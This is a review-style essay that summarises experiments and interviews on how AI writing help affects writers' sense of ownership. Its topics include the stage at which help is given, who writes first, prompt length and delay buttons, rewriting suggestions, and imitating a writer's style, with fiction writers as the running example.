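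The size of that gap deserves little weight because participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, and ChatGPT drafted from the topic alone, whereas Gero and colleagues' participants had supplied an outline. The link between the amount of AI text and ownership seems to hold for fiction, since it was as strong for the stories in *CoAuthor* as for the essays.

The planning result is harder to apply to novels. The plan for a short essay on a set topic is a handful of claims that many people would choose. In a novel, one suggestion can change everything that follows. If the AI suggests that the older sister in the bicycle-shop story forged the ledger, and the writer agrees, every earlier scene between the sisters needs a second meaning. In a count of ideas, this would be a single contribution from the AI, but the writer might feel that the book had become somebody else's. Hu and colleagues (2026),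 who studied ten fiction authors before designing a co-writing system called Plotania, found a tension between getting structured help from AI and keeping authorial ownership.

A novelist who thinks that plots are easy to come by and that the writing is what counts might lose little sense of ownership even if the tool contributes a lot to the plan.

### Guarding the ideas or the sentences

Reza and colleagues found both attitudes when they followed their review of 109 papers with interviews. They asked 15 writers aged 18 to 34, including novelists, academics, a poet and a screenwriter, how AI affected their sense of ownership at each stage of writing. The writers wanted to keep whatever they saw as their main contribution and were more willing to hand over the rest. In writing meant to convey ideas or information, such as academic work, they wanted to keep the planning. Where style and voice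 mattered most, as in fiction, they wanted to keep the wording and revising and were more open to help with ideas.

One interviewee, a literary novelist who also writes research papers, held both views. The novelist was happy to delegate most of the writing of a paper because the interesting work lay in the research. In fiction, the novelist felt the most ownership over "how sentences are sculpted" and saw many of the ideas as already "out in the ether culturally". This suggests that a writer's view depends on the kind of writing as much as on the writer.

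A writer may also want help with some parts of a draft but not others. One hobbyist fantasy writer used AI for story prompts and early world-building to get to the writing sooner. This writer wanted the dialogue and the characters' thoughts to be their own work, but welcomed help with describing settings, which they found difficult. In Gero and colleagues' drafting condition, the AI wrote the whole essay, so the work was not divided in this way.

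All the quotations in Reza and colleagues' table of what form-focused writers want come from these two fiction writers, which is limited evidence for a claim about creative writers in general. All 15 interviewees had also used AI writing tools before, so the study left out anyone who refuses to use them. The paper also cites earlier research with conflicting findings, in which some writers felt that help with ideas particularly threatened their ownership and regarded struggling with writer's block as part of being a writer.

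The other half of the distinction has exceptions too. In *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that journalists and science communicators saw AI-generated ideas and drafts as a threat to their autonomy and skills. These writers were also wary of having AI adjust the voice of a piece, although they write mainly to convey information and would be expected to be relaxed about wording. They felt that it would take away opportunities to reflect and think critically.

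The interviews and the experiment seem to conflict. Essays are mostly about content, so Reza and colleagues' account suggests that essayists should mind planning help the most, yet planning help reduced the sense of ownership of Gero and colleagues' participants the least. But people who received planning help still did most of the planning, whereas people who received a draft got more of the AI's ideas along with its prose, which largely resolves the conflict. A full draft is therefore more likely than a list of suggestions to weaken an essayist's sense of owning the argument.

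Such an essayist could ask the AI for objections and missing points while planning and expect to lose little ownership, but shouldn't expect a much better essay. Letting the AI draft from the outline would probably improve the essay more. The essayist would then need to check the draft for claims, examples and replies that were not in the outline, and decide whether to stand behind each one. This may restore only part of the lost ownership, since people in the drafting group could revise their essays and still felt the least ownership.

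A novelist who cares most about sentences may accept help with the plot, but help with revising may be riskier than the essay experiment suggests. According to the summary, participants saw the AI's revisions as surface changes that left the core meaning alone, but wording is a large part of a stylist's work. The novelist in Reza and colleagues' interviews deliberately breaks grammatical conventions and did not want an AI to change those choices. Even a tool that only corrected comma splices could therefore damage the part of the book this writer most wants to own.

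A crime novelist whose books depend on an ingenious puzzle might be closer to the essayist. The novelist may hardly care if the AI polishes a plain description of the house, but if it works out how the murderer gave himself away, it has supplied the part the novelist would most like credit for. Drafting is a problem for both novelists, because a full draft supplies the sentences and fills in whatever the plot outline left open.

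Research tools for creative writing do not fit these preferences very well. Reza and colleagues classified 20 creative-writing systems by design strategy, and ten used active co-writing, in which the AI typically produces text for the finished work. They consider this the strategy most likely to threaten writers' sense of ownership.

### Who writes first?

Even within the same stage of writing, there is some direct evidence for stories that it matters whether the writer or the AI goes first. In an experiment reported in *Whodunit?* (Sharma and Mehler, 2025), 60 people wrote a professional email or a creative story. Either the person started the text and the AI refined it, or the AI produced the draft and the person refined it. People felt more ownership when they had started the text themselves, and often felt more creative and confident too. They were about equally willing to accept the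 technology in either order, so a tool's popularity would not show whether it reduced ownership.

The experiment was small, with two tasks, two arrangements and perhaps as few as 15 people in each combination. That is too few to tell whether order matters more for a story than for an email. But the result agrees with the much larger experiment by Zwingmann and colleagues on journalistic articles.

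*PeerPen* offers a possible reason. Its 15 participants replied to posts from people in distress, using one button that drafted a reply and another that suggested improvements to a reply already in the box. The improvements appeared as insertions and replacements that participants could accept one at a time. The paper argues that people felt more like authors when they supplied the intention behind the reply and directed the changes. Someone who writes first has already decided what to tell the other person, so the AI can only help them say it, while someone who starts from an AI draft has to work out whether they agree with it.

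Writing first did not satisfy everyone, though. On average, participants agreed that the revised replies preserved their content (4.33 out of 5) and their style (4.22), but the ratings varied widely. One participant felt that using AI for such a reply was cheating, however good the text was. Mental-health replies are also very different from fiction. Their readers want to know that somebody cared enough to write, so the writers have a reason to worry about authorship that novelists don't.

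Whoever writes first also tends to write more of the text, and none of these studies kept the shares equal. Researchers could separate the two effects by having a person and an AI each write half of a story and varying only who writes the opening. The opening introduces the characters and the problem, so people who write it might feel more ownership of the whole story than people who write the same number of words later on.

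Timing seems to matter within the planning stage too. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a claim, such as "urine can make a jellyfish sting worse." Half could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, from the start. The others had to think of at least three ideas themselves before they could use it. People who had to wait produced more ideas, and their ideas were less similar to the AI's. They also reported more autonomy and ownership.

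The rule explains some of this. It guaranteed that everyone in the second group had at least three ideas of their own, while people in the first group could stop after submitting three from the AI. The second group also spent longer on the task, about 12 minutes compared with just under 10. Still, the rule is easy to try in fiction. A novelist stuck on an ending could write down three possibilities before asking the AI for more. Even if they chose one of the AI's endings, they would have their own to compare it with.

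## Does putting more work into the prompt make the result feel like one's own?

A writer who has a chatbot draft a story still decides how much to put into the prompt. For the bicycle-shop scene, the prompt could be three words ("sisters, shop, ledger") or a full page specifying who finds the ledger, what the other sister says and how the scene ends. According to the theory of psychological ownership, the fuller prompt should make the story feel more like the writer's own, because it takes more effort and gives the writer more control. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested this with stories of 150 to 200 words.

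### Longer prompts help, up to a point

In the first experiment, 31 people each produced four stories about sets of three nouns supplied by the researchers, such as a boy, a boat and a cat. They wrote one story themselves. For the other three, they wrote prompts of three words, 50 to 100 words and 150 to 200 words, which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, turned into stories. They could submit each prompt only once, and the task ended when the story appeared. Participants then rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7 on four questions, and Joshi and Vogel averaged the ratings.

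| | 3-word prompt | 50–100 words | 150–200 words | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 1.80 | 3.90 | 4.57 | 6.29 |
| Words the person wrote (average) | 3 | 67 | 160 | 171 |
| Likeness of the story to what they wrote (0–1) | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.61 | 2.68 | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| Effort (1–7) | 1.39 | 3.39 | 3.94 | 4.35 |
| Minutes spent writing | 5.3 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 9.5 |

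Writers' sense of ownership differed significantly between every pair of conditions, but the first few sentences of the prompt made the most difference. Lengthening the prompt from three words to about 67 closed nearly half of the gap between the shortest prompt and writing alone, while adding another 93 words closed only about 15% more.

The three-word prompt is an extreme case because most people typed the nouns the researchers had given them, and so contributed nothing to the story. A writer who comes up with "sisters, shop, ledger" has at least chosen the subject. Part of the rise from 1.80 to 3.90 may therefore come from contributing anything at all.

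In the second experiment, 34 new people wrote even longer prompts. Ownership averaged 4.69 with prompts of 150 to 200 words, 4.70 with 175 to 200 words and 4.54 with 200 to 250 words, compared with 6.19 for stories people wrote alone. Ownership levelled off about a point and a half below the rating for writing alone, even when the prompt was longer than the story.

### Effort, control over the plot, or likeness to the prompt?

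A longer prompt takes more effort, settles more of the plot and produces a story that is more like what the person wrote. Any of these could increase ownership. In the first experiment, ownership correlated with the story's likeness to the prompt at 0.75, with the number of words in the prompt at 0.72, with effort at 0.66 and with mental demand at 0.65. These correlations don't show which cause matters most, because the word minimum raised all four measures at once and the figures are too close together.

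Control over the plot was not measured separately, so the evidence for it comes from the prompts and from people's comments. Of the 62 longer prompts in the first experiment, 58 contained details of the plot. The other four contained only instructions, such as a request for words that children could understand. Eight people said that adding detail made them feel more ownership. One explained that "with longer prompts, I could influence what was on display".

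The differences between conditions are more informative than the correlations. Prompts of 50 to 100 words took no longer to write than three-word prompts, yet ownership was twice as high, so time alone can't explain the increase. Writing a 150-word prompt took about as long as writing alone, and people reported about as much effort and mental demand, but ownership was 1.72 points lower with the prompt. Effort may help explain why people feel more ownership with long prompts than with short ones, but it can't explain why they feel even more when they write alone. Control and likeness could explain both, since people who write alone decide everything and get exactly the text they wrote.

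In the second experiment, the correlations were much weaker (0.22 to 0.48 where they were significant). Everyone wrote at least 150 words and reported similar effort in every condition, which left little variation to correlate. The weaker correlations therefore don't mean that effort and likeness had stopped mattering.

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, offer separate evidence that effort is only part of the explanation. They measured authenticity, the feeling of being oneself while making something, which is related to ownership but not the same. In one study, 250 British adults recalled a creative work they had made with AI and one they had made without it, most often writing or visual art. Participants rated authenticity at 4.97 out of 7 for the AI-assisted work and 6.21 for the work made without AI. They also rated the AI-assisted work as less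 effortful, but the gap in authenticity remained after adjusting for effort. In an analysis of several possible explanations, effort accounted for about 13% of the gap, and the feeling that the work contained the person's love accounted for about 41%.

One weakness of the comparison is that people may use AI for projects they already care less about. Carson and colleagues later tried to change how much love people felt their work contained by having them dwell on either the exciting or the dull parts of making it. Neither love nor authenticity changed significantly, so the study could not show that one causes the other.

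In a more direct test, every participant would write a 100-word prompt, and the model would keep the planned ending for half of them and replace it for the rest. Both groups would have done the same work, so any difference in their sense of ownership would have to come from control over the plot or from how closely the story matched the prompt.

### Why a prompt as long as the story still falls short

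Once prompts reached 150 words, writing more did not make the stories any closer to them, and Joshi and Vogel suspect that this is why ownership levelled off. A model that included every detail of the prompt might therefore raise ownership further. When they gave the same prompts to two newer models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the stories were no closer to the prompts. However, both models are now old, and current ones may follow a detailed prompt better.

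Even if the model followed the plot more closely, writers might still not feel that the result was their own, because the model also replaces their wording. In the first experiment, 40% of the longer prompts consisted only of plot and read like partly finished stories. Suppose a participant types, "Nell ran her thumb down the names and didn't read out the one she knew." The model returns, "Nell gasped as the ledger revealed a shocking secret." The event is the same, but the new sentence lacks the restraint of the original. A person who writes 160 words of this kind has done most of the work of writing a story, but the model has replaced their prose.

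In *TombWriter* (2026), all five participants who used the story-writing tool of that name said they owned what they had produced, but several similarly distinguished ownership from voice. One described feeling like they were "watching a tool write a story". Another said that getting the AI to stay close to their vision increased their sense of ownership. A third counted a story as theirs if it would not exist without them. That test fits the very low ratings for three-word prompts, since the researchers had supplied the nouns and anyone could have typed them. It would also let a writer claim a story after supplying only an original premise, so it can't explain why people felt less ownership of stories they had planned in detail.

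Participants could not respond to the story, which probably mattered too. People who use a chatbot can usually ask for changes, reject a draft or put their own sentences back. Joshi and Vogel acknowledge that they tested only a single prompt and that a conversation might work differently. Letting some participants restore their own wording would show how much of the remaining gap comes from losing that wording.

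### A button that slows down short prompts

People rarely write 150-word prompts unless something makes them. Joshi and Vogel therefore designed a submit button that the writer has to hold down if the prompt is short. The holding time depends on the number of words:

holding time = maximum delay × (1 − words written ÷ 150)

For prompts of 150 words or more, the button works with a normal click. With a maximum delay of 20 seconds, a 15-word prompt requires holding the button for 20 × (1 − 0.1) = 18 seconds.

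| Words written | Holding time, 20-second maximum | Holding time, 60-second maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 75 | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 135 | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 150 or more | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |

A bar under the button fills as the writer types or holds the button down. Writers who let go too early lose the progress they made by holding.

In a third experiment, 156 people each used one version of the button to write prompts for four stories. The delay roughly doubled prompt length, but the bar alone had no detectable effect. Prompts averaged 35 words with an ordinary button, 28 with a bar but no delay, 77 with a maximum delay of 20 seconds, and 75 with a maximum of 60 seconds. A strict 150-word minimum produced an average of 165 words.

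The average of 77 words is misleading because people tended to write prompts of either at most 50 words or at least 150. On their first story with a delay, about half of the participants lengthened their prompt after trying to submit it, and 27% added at least 50 words. Nearly all the rest left it unchanged. Some had already written a long prompt and had no reason to change it, while others preferred to hold the button.

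Holding the button is nearly always quicker than writing a longer prompt. Each extra word saves about 0.13 seconds of holding with the 20-second maximum, and 0.4 seconds with the 60-second maximum. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 1.5 seconds per word, plus the time to think of it. This may be why tripling the maximum delay did not produce longer prompts. The people who wrote more presumably disliked holding the button, or found that the interruption made them think again. One said it "pushed me to be more creative".

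### Does the delay increase ownership?

The button experiment did not test this, because Joshi and Vogel were interested in prompt length and did not ask about ownership after each story. They nevertheless conclude that a delay can increase prompt length "along with psychological ownership". They inferred this from two findings, that the delay produces longer prompts and that longer prompts increase ownership. The inference is reasonable, but a person who adds words only to get past a delay might not feel the same ownership as someone who has more to say.

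*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* tested the effect on ownership directly, with a newer model, GPT-4.5. In the first experiment, 29 people wrote prompts for short stories using an ordinary button, a button with a maximum delay of 60 seconds, and a slider. The slider worked like the delayed button, except that people filled the bar by moving the slider up and down. A 15-word prompt required 203 movements, and a 150-word prompt required none. In the second experiment, 30 new people used the same three designs, but whenever they stopped typing, an AI also suggested ways to expand the prompt through questions, such as how the relationship between the characters influences the story.

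| Median result | Ordinary button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without suggestions** | | | |
| Words in the prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership (0–100) | 28 | 41 | 48 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| **With suggestions** | | | |
| Words in the prompt | 19 | 155 | 151 |
| Ownership (0–100) | 40 | 59 | 49 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 10 | 36 | 31 |

Both the delay and the slider significantly increased ownership in each experiment. However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase could come from practice or from warming up to the task. Joshi and Vogel chose this order so that people would not keep writing long prompts out of habit.

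The suggestions added more than 100 words to the typical prompt in the two slower designs, yet Joshi and Vogel detected no further increase in ownership. They argue that thinking matters more to ownership than prompt length does. Ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50 and 0.62 in the two experiments) than with word count (0.28 and 0.37), and mental demand was the most important predictor in a further analysis. They also suggest that the AI's questions may have influenced what people wrote, making the stories feel less like their own.

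Both explanations are uncertain. The comparison used two separate groups of about 30 people, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect of the suggestions on ownership. Mental demand may not increase ownership, because people who care about a story are likely to think harder about it and to feel more ownership anyway.

Pointless work, such as moving the slider, may also increase writers' sense of ownership. One participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story because they "sort of had to work for it". If this reaction is common, designers could make people feel more ownership without giving them more control over the text. An experiment could test this by requiring the same number of slider movements regardless of prompt length.

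*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* suggests that work on the text matters more for ownership. In it, 24 people wrote answers of 50 to 80 words to essay questions. Ownership averaged 2.00 out of 5 with an ordinary chatbot, 3.00 with one whose replies were readable only while the person held down four keys, and 4.25 with one that replied only with questions. Even the increase to 3.00 may not have come from the physical effort, because holding the keys made it impractical to copy the reply, so people had to write more themselves.

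### Does it help to rewrite what the AI has written?

Writers can also put in the work after the AI has produced its text. For *Ai.llude* (2024), Zhou and Sterman built a text editor meant to encourage this by offering suggestions that writers could not use as they stood. Twenty-seven creative writers, mostly students or recent graduates, each spent about an hour writing a short story with it. They could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for two kinds of suggestion. One was a fluent continuation of the story. The other combined four unrelated fragments: a plot turn, a detail of the setting, something happening in the background and a whimsical continuation.

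The fragments did lead to more rewriting. On average, writers kept 60% of the words in a fluent continuation and 16% of those in a set of fragments. The design explains some of that difference, because a writer who picks one fragment out of four and leaves it unchanged has already discarded about three-quarters of the suggestion. The number of edits is better evidence of rewriting, and was nearly twice as high for the fragments (795 compared with 444).

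Feeling more ownership was only weakly correlated with having less AI text in the story (0.2, or 0.3 when Zhou and Sterman looked only at the text within suggestions) and with making more edits (0.1). With 27 people, a correlation must reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so these results are compatible with no relationship. Zhou and Sterman call the connection unclear, and *CoAuthor* had found a similarly weak link with editing in a much larger collection.

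The experiment also could not show whether the fragments increased ownership, because everyone had access to both kinds of suggestion and rated ownership of the finished story. Testing this would require separate groups. Counting edits may also miss much of what matters. Some writers took a plot idea from a suggestion and then deleted every word of it, while others made only small changes so that a passage matched their style.

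Writers liked the fluent continuations because they were easy to use and helped when the writers got stuck. The fragments took more work but helped them compare directions for the story. Zhou and Sterman abandoned an early version without punctuation or capital letters after pilot tests because it was too hard to read. Making a suggestion harder to use helps only if the extra work is part of writing the story.

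### Is the extra work worth it?

People use AI largely to save time and effort, and these designs reduce those savings. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, using a 150-word prompt took about a minute less than writing the story alone, which was not a significant difference, and people felt much less ownership of the result. Joshi and Vogel did not measure the quality of the stories, so the AI may have helped in ways the ratings missed. But someone who mainly wants to feel that a very short story is theirs would do better to write it themselves.

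*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* reports less favorable results. Writing with each of the six slower chatbots it tested took longer, on average, than writing without AI, yet people still felt the most ownership when they wrote alone. One chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words and limited its reply to about half the length of the person's prompt. A participant called supplying 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off". Another got round the rule by adding strings of repeated letters, which made the prompt longer but took no more thought.

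One reply is that very short texts leave little time to save, whereas a novelist might get a whole chapter from a 150-word prompt. But that prompt would be less than 4% of the length of a 4,000-word chapter, and the model would have to invent nearly everything else. Joshi and Vogel's experiments can't show whether ownership depends on the prompt's absolute length or its length relative to the story. If relative length is what matters, the novelist would need a prompt about as long as the chapter to reach the level at which participants' sense of ownership stopped rising.

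Writers can gain a much stronger sense of ownership from a modest amount of extra work. Prompts of 50 to 100 words took about 40% of the time people needed to write a story alone, and ownership was more than twice as high as with three-word prompts. The delay and the slider also caused little frustration, with medians of 10 and 6 out of 100, compared with 1 for the ordinary button. However, the participants were paid for their time, and a writer facing a deadline might be less patient.

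Joshi and Vogel's follow-up suggests letting writers switch on the extra step themselves, as some people do with apps that lock them out of their phones. Someone who wants a quick draft and doesn't care whose it feels like could then leave it off. This would also suit the way people's needs change during a task. One participant in the chatbot study wanted questions while looking for ideas, but direct examples on request. In one task, the same person had already settled on an argument and found further questions frustrating.

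The drawback is that the people who turn on the delay may be those who would have written detailed prompts anyway. It could still help a novelist who means to plan each scene properly but tends to type one line late at night. They could turn it off when they only need a back-cover blurb.

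## Does a tool that imitates the writer's style preserve ownership?

People who plan a story in detail can still feel that the result isn't theirs, perhaps because the model has replaced their wording. Style personalisation, which adapts a tool's output to samples of the writer's earlier text, might prevent this, but experiments seem to have produced conflicting results on whether it helps.

### How a tool copies a style

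The simpler method is to put samples of the person's writing in the prompt. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave the model samples of an author's writing and a summary of what to write, and told it to copy the author's tone, word choice and sentence structure. This method doesn't change the model, so every prompt has to include the samples.

The other method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on the person's writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the work of 30 living authors. The researchers paired each passage with a description of its content, then trained the model to produce the passage from the description. This took, on average, 583 times as many tokens as putting examples in the prompt. An established novelist may have published enough work for that, but someone writing a first short story hasn't.

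Neither method gives the writer more control over the text. Suppose the author of the bicycle-shop story supplies samples full of short sentences and characters who avoid saying what they mean. The tool suggests, "Nell shut the ledger and asked who wanted tea." The author could easily have written that sentence, but the idea that Nell hides the debts from her sister came from the tool.

Imitating the writer's style might still increase ownership by linking the text to the writer's identity. Zhang and colleagues draw on the idea that people treat some possessions and creations as part of themselves, so a sentence that sounds like the writer may be easier to accept as "mine". *AI Personalization Paradox* draws on research suggesting that people unconsciously prefer things they associate with themselves. It warns that writers might therefore accept a familiar-sounding suggestion without examining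 it, and lose some control while feeling more ownership.

### More ownership, mostly of the cover letter

Zhang and colleagues tested style personalisation in late 2025 on 176 people with university degrees, using the sentence-completion tool described at the start. Each person wrote three professional texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a proposal for a product feature with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style and tone coach. A randomly chosen half also submitted a sample of their writing. GPT-4o summarised the sample as five traits, such as tone and sentence structure, and the tool included this summary in its requests for suggestions.

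On a 7-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. We can't attribute these drops to AI alone, because the kind of help changed along with the task. Nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter without AI, and people may feel less attached to a proposal for an invented product than to an email. The drops are consistent with the results of experiments that kept the type of text the same, such as Dhillon and colleagues' essay experiment.

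This problem doesn't affect the personalisation result, because both groups wrote the same three texts. People who had given a sample reported 0.43 points more ownership on average, but that average includes the email, which everyone wrote without AI help. The table gives separate results for the three tasks, calculated by combining the subgroup averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

| | Email, no AI | Proposal, ordinary suggestions | Cover letter, "Emma" |
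|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership (1–7)** | | | |
| No writing sample | 5.58 | 4.43 | 4.35 |
| Writing sample | 5.68 | 4.77 | 5.21 |
| Difference | +0.10 | +0.34 | +0.86 |
| **Satisfaction (1–7)** | | | |
| No writing sample | 4.70 | 5.21 | 5.40 |
| Writing sample | 4.98 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Difference | +0.28 | +0.36 | +0.42 |

Of the three differences in ownership, only the cover letter's was statistically significant. Personalisation narrowed the gap between the cover letter and the email by about three-fifths, but the gap between the proposal and the email by only about a fifth.

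The mixing of task and help also makes it hard to tell why the cover letter benefited more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a coach and a personal style work well together. Voice may also matter more in a cover letter because it is about the applicant. A third possibility is that Emma's ordinary style was worse, so personalisation had more jargon to remove. Emma's instructions, unlike those for the proposal, asked for "enhanced vocabulary", and without a sample it produced phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset".

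People were more satisfied with the two texts they wrote with AI than with the email they wrote without it, although they felt less ownership of them. Those who had given a writing sample were more satisfied with all three texts, including the email, so the imitation of their style probably explains little of their higher satisfaction.

People who had given a sample also used more AI text, by about five percentage points on average. The emails contained no AI text, so the difference in the other two tasks must have been about seven points, an increase from roughly a quarter of the text to a third. In most of the earlier experiments, people felt less ownership when they used more AI text. Zhang and colleagues argue that a suggestion in the writer's own voice feels like an extension of what the writer meant to say. The figures would also be consistent with writers handing over more of the wording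 and noticing less of it.

A sample can also lead the tool to imitate the wrong style. One participant submitted a short story about the joy of gardening. For that person's cover letter, the tool compared the effect of some software to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". This may be a fair imitation of the story, but it doesn't suit a cover letter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that voice depends on context. A novelist would have the same problem with a book narrated partly by a twelve-year-old and partly by her grandfather.

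### When personalisation reduced ownership

The drop in ownership that *AI Personalization Paradox* found came from personalising the AI's source material, not its writing style. The 46 participants each read two newspaper articles that took opposite sides on a topic such as vaping, then wrote an argumentative essay of 350 to 500 words. They could request suggestions from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. For 24 participants, the AI used only the passages they had highlighted. For the other 22, it used the full articles. The researchers told all participants which material their AI would use.

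| Average result | AI used highlights | AI used full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 3.72 | 4.80 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 4.39 | 5.38 |
| Share of the articles highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| Share of AI passages accepted | 49% | 31% |
| Share of the essay that was unchanged AI text | 92% | 71% |
| Edits | 588 | 1,847 |
| Words in the essay | 415 | 515 |

The researchers conclude that highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI". People normally highlight a passage because it seems important, but these participants marked nearly half of what they read, apparently to give the AI enough material, and then accepted much of what it wrote. They also spent about 45% longer reading than the other group, but this extra work went mostly into supplying the AI rather than into the essay, and they felt less ownership.

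Within the highlighting group, people who highlighted more felt less ownership, with a correlation of −0.45. That fits the explanation, but people who had already decided to let the AI write the essay would also have had good reason to highlight a lot. The personalisation may also not have worked as intended, because participants in the highlighting group did not report that the AI's output matched their own ideas significantly better.

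A novelist who uploads forty pages of research notes and asks an AI for a scene based on them is doing something similar. The experiment gives reason to expect that the scene won't feel much like the novelist's own, even though it is based on their own notes. It doesn't show whether the scene would feel more like theirs if the AI wrote it in their style.

### Why the results differ

Draxler and colleagues did test style. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on people's own writing and found no effect on people's sense of ownership of the postcards it wrote. The disagreement about style is therefore between their experiment and Zhang and colleagues'.

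The two studies differ in what their comparison groups believed. Draxler and colleagues told everyone that the AI was personalised, although for half of them it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues asked only half of their participants for a writing sample, and those people may have expected the suggestions to sound like them. That expectation could explain some of the gain in ownership. The email results suggest that giving a sample doesn't make people feel more ownership of everything they write afterwards, but they don't rule out an effect that begins when the suggestions appear. A study could give both groups the same expectations by collecting a sample from everyone, then having the tool use each person's own traits for half of them and a stranger's traits for the rest.

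The imitation may also have been too weak to matter in the postcard experiment. On a 0-to-1 scale of likeness to the person's own writing, the fine-tuned model's postcards scored 0.77 and the ordinary ones scored 0.72. We can't say whether Zhang and colleagues' tool did better, because they relied on reading the drafts and did not measure likeness. *Catch Me If You Can?* concluded in 2025 that models still struggled to imitate everyday writers, though newer models may be better.

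Length may also explain the difference. A suggested sentence only has to fit in with the writer's own sentences, whereas a whole postcard has to sound like the writer throughout, and the AI has also decided what it says. If length is the explanation, style personalisation would preserve ownership better for a novelist who accepts an occasional sentence than for one who asks for chapters. Nobody has directly compared sentence suggestions with whole texts. The tasks also differed, and people may care less about their voice in a postcard from a trip they never took than in a job application.

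The simplest explanation for the different results is that Draxler and colleagues had only 30 participants, about 15 in each group. Their study could easily have missed an effect of the size that Zhang and colleagues found, so it is weak evidence that style makes no difference.

The contrast with *AI Personalization Paradox* may be partly due to the studies asking different questions about ownership. *AI Personalization Paradox* asked people whether they were the "main contributor" to the essay, and someone whose essay was 92% unchanged AI text could hardly agree. Zhang and colleagues asked about personal and emotional connection, which could increase because a text sounds right, even if the person wrote less of it.

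The best evidence suggests that a tool that imitates the writer's style can restore some sense of ownership when its suggestions are short, but this comes from one experiment, which found a clear effect in one of its two professional tasks. None of the three experiments involved fiction.

### Does the text have to sound like the writer, or only seem to?

People may not be good judges of whether a text sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed a few details, received a draft from o4-mini, a 2025 model, and edited it to match their own style. Software then compared the style of the versions.

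Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the drafts remained closer to the AI's. The edited texts also resembled other people's edited texts more than the same person's unaided writing. Yet participants rated the edited texts just as true to their own style as their unaided writing. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the software's measurements.

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have removed the habits they associate with AI, such as overusing dashes, and overlooked the rest. Or the software may count features that people don't consider part of their style. The software also had to compare texts written for different purposes, which could make an edited draft seem less like the writer's own work than it was.

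The study's participants were not asked about ownership. But if ownership depends on whether a text seems right to the writer, an imperfect imitation could be enough to preserve it. A writer's style could then drift towards the AI's without the writer minding or even noticing. Some edits were also too particular for a short list of traits to capture. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", a preference that a description such as "warm and informal" would miss.

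Other studies suggest that voice is only one source of ownership. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) felt less ownership when a text didn't reflect their style, but they also tied ownership to having their own ideas in the text and doing the writing themselves. Several users of *TombWriter* considered stories their own even when the stories didn't sound like them, but the paper suggests that this might not satisfy professionals whose identity depends on their voice. In *PeerPen*, suggestions that didn't sound like the participants needed more editing when they most wanted their replies to feel personal. Better imitation would remove the need for that editing, but the editing may have been part of what made the replies theirs.

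A tool may also be able to keep a writer's voice without copying it. *CoWriter* (2026) guides a person and a language model through methods that human co-authors use. Participants found the resulting documents truer to their voice, and more their own, than those they produced with a comparison tool. Independent readers also found the style more human.

### What professional writers said about sounding like themselves

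The fullest account from professionals is an older study, *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), for which Hwang, Liao and colleagues interviewed 19 writers in 2023, including novelists, a poet and a screenwriter. Each wrote two passages of about 200 words with sentence suggestions from GPT-4. In one session, the model also had a 200-word sample of the writer's work. The writers compared the two sessions before learning which one had used the sample.

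Most participants preferred the personalised tool. One compared it to "a partner that energizes you", and the ordinary version to someone who makes a lot of suggestions you don't like. Many said the personalised tool saved them from repeatedly adjusting sentences to fit their voice.

They also worried about it for the same reason. Many felt they had contributed more with the ordinary tool because they had to revise its suggestions. Experienced writers feared that beginners who had not yet found a style would accept too much from a tool that seemed to supply one. On average, however, the writers accepted suggestions from both versions at about the same rate. There were large exceptions, including one writer who accepted 71% of the personalised suggestions and 20% of the others. With 19 people and such short passages, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

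Hwang and colleagues also showed work by six of the writers to 30 keen readers, who saw no difference in how well the two versions preserved the author's voice. Their ratings averaged 3.30 out of 5 for the personalised version and 3.37 for the ordinary one. So the writers' preference did not depend on a difference these readers could detect. However, the readers were new to the authors and might have been more sensitive to the voice of a favourite novelist.

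Style mattered less to the writers' idea of authenticity than Hwang and colleagues had expected from literary theory. The writers spoke more about putting their own experience into the work and being able to stand behind it. An Asian American romance writer said that ChatGPT could assemble a story about being Asian American from online sources, but doubted that it would have "the true authenticity behind it". Even a perfect imitation of this writer's style would not meet that objection. Most of the writers nevertheless accepted AI-assisted work as authentic if they had contributed more than the AI. They judged contribution by who decided what went into the text, which one writer called "content gatekeeping", rather than by who typed more of it.

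A writer who holds this view could feel ownership of a suggestion in any style, as long as they had considered it and chosen to keep it. Personalising the style would then help by making more suggestions worth keeping, but it would do harm if the writer stopped checking them as a result.

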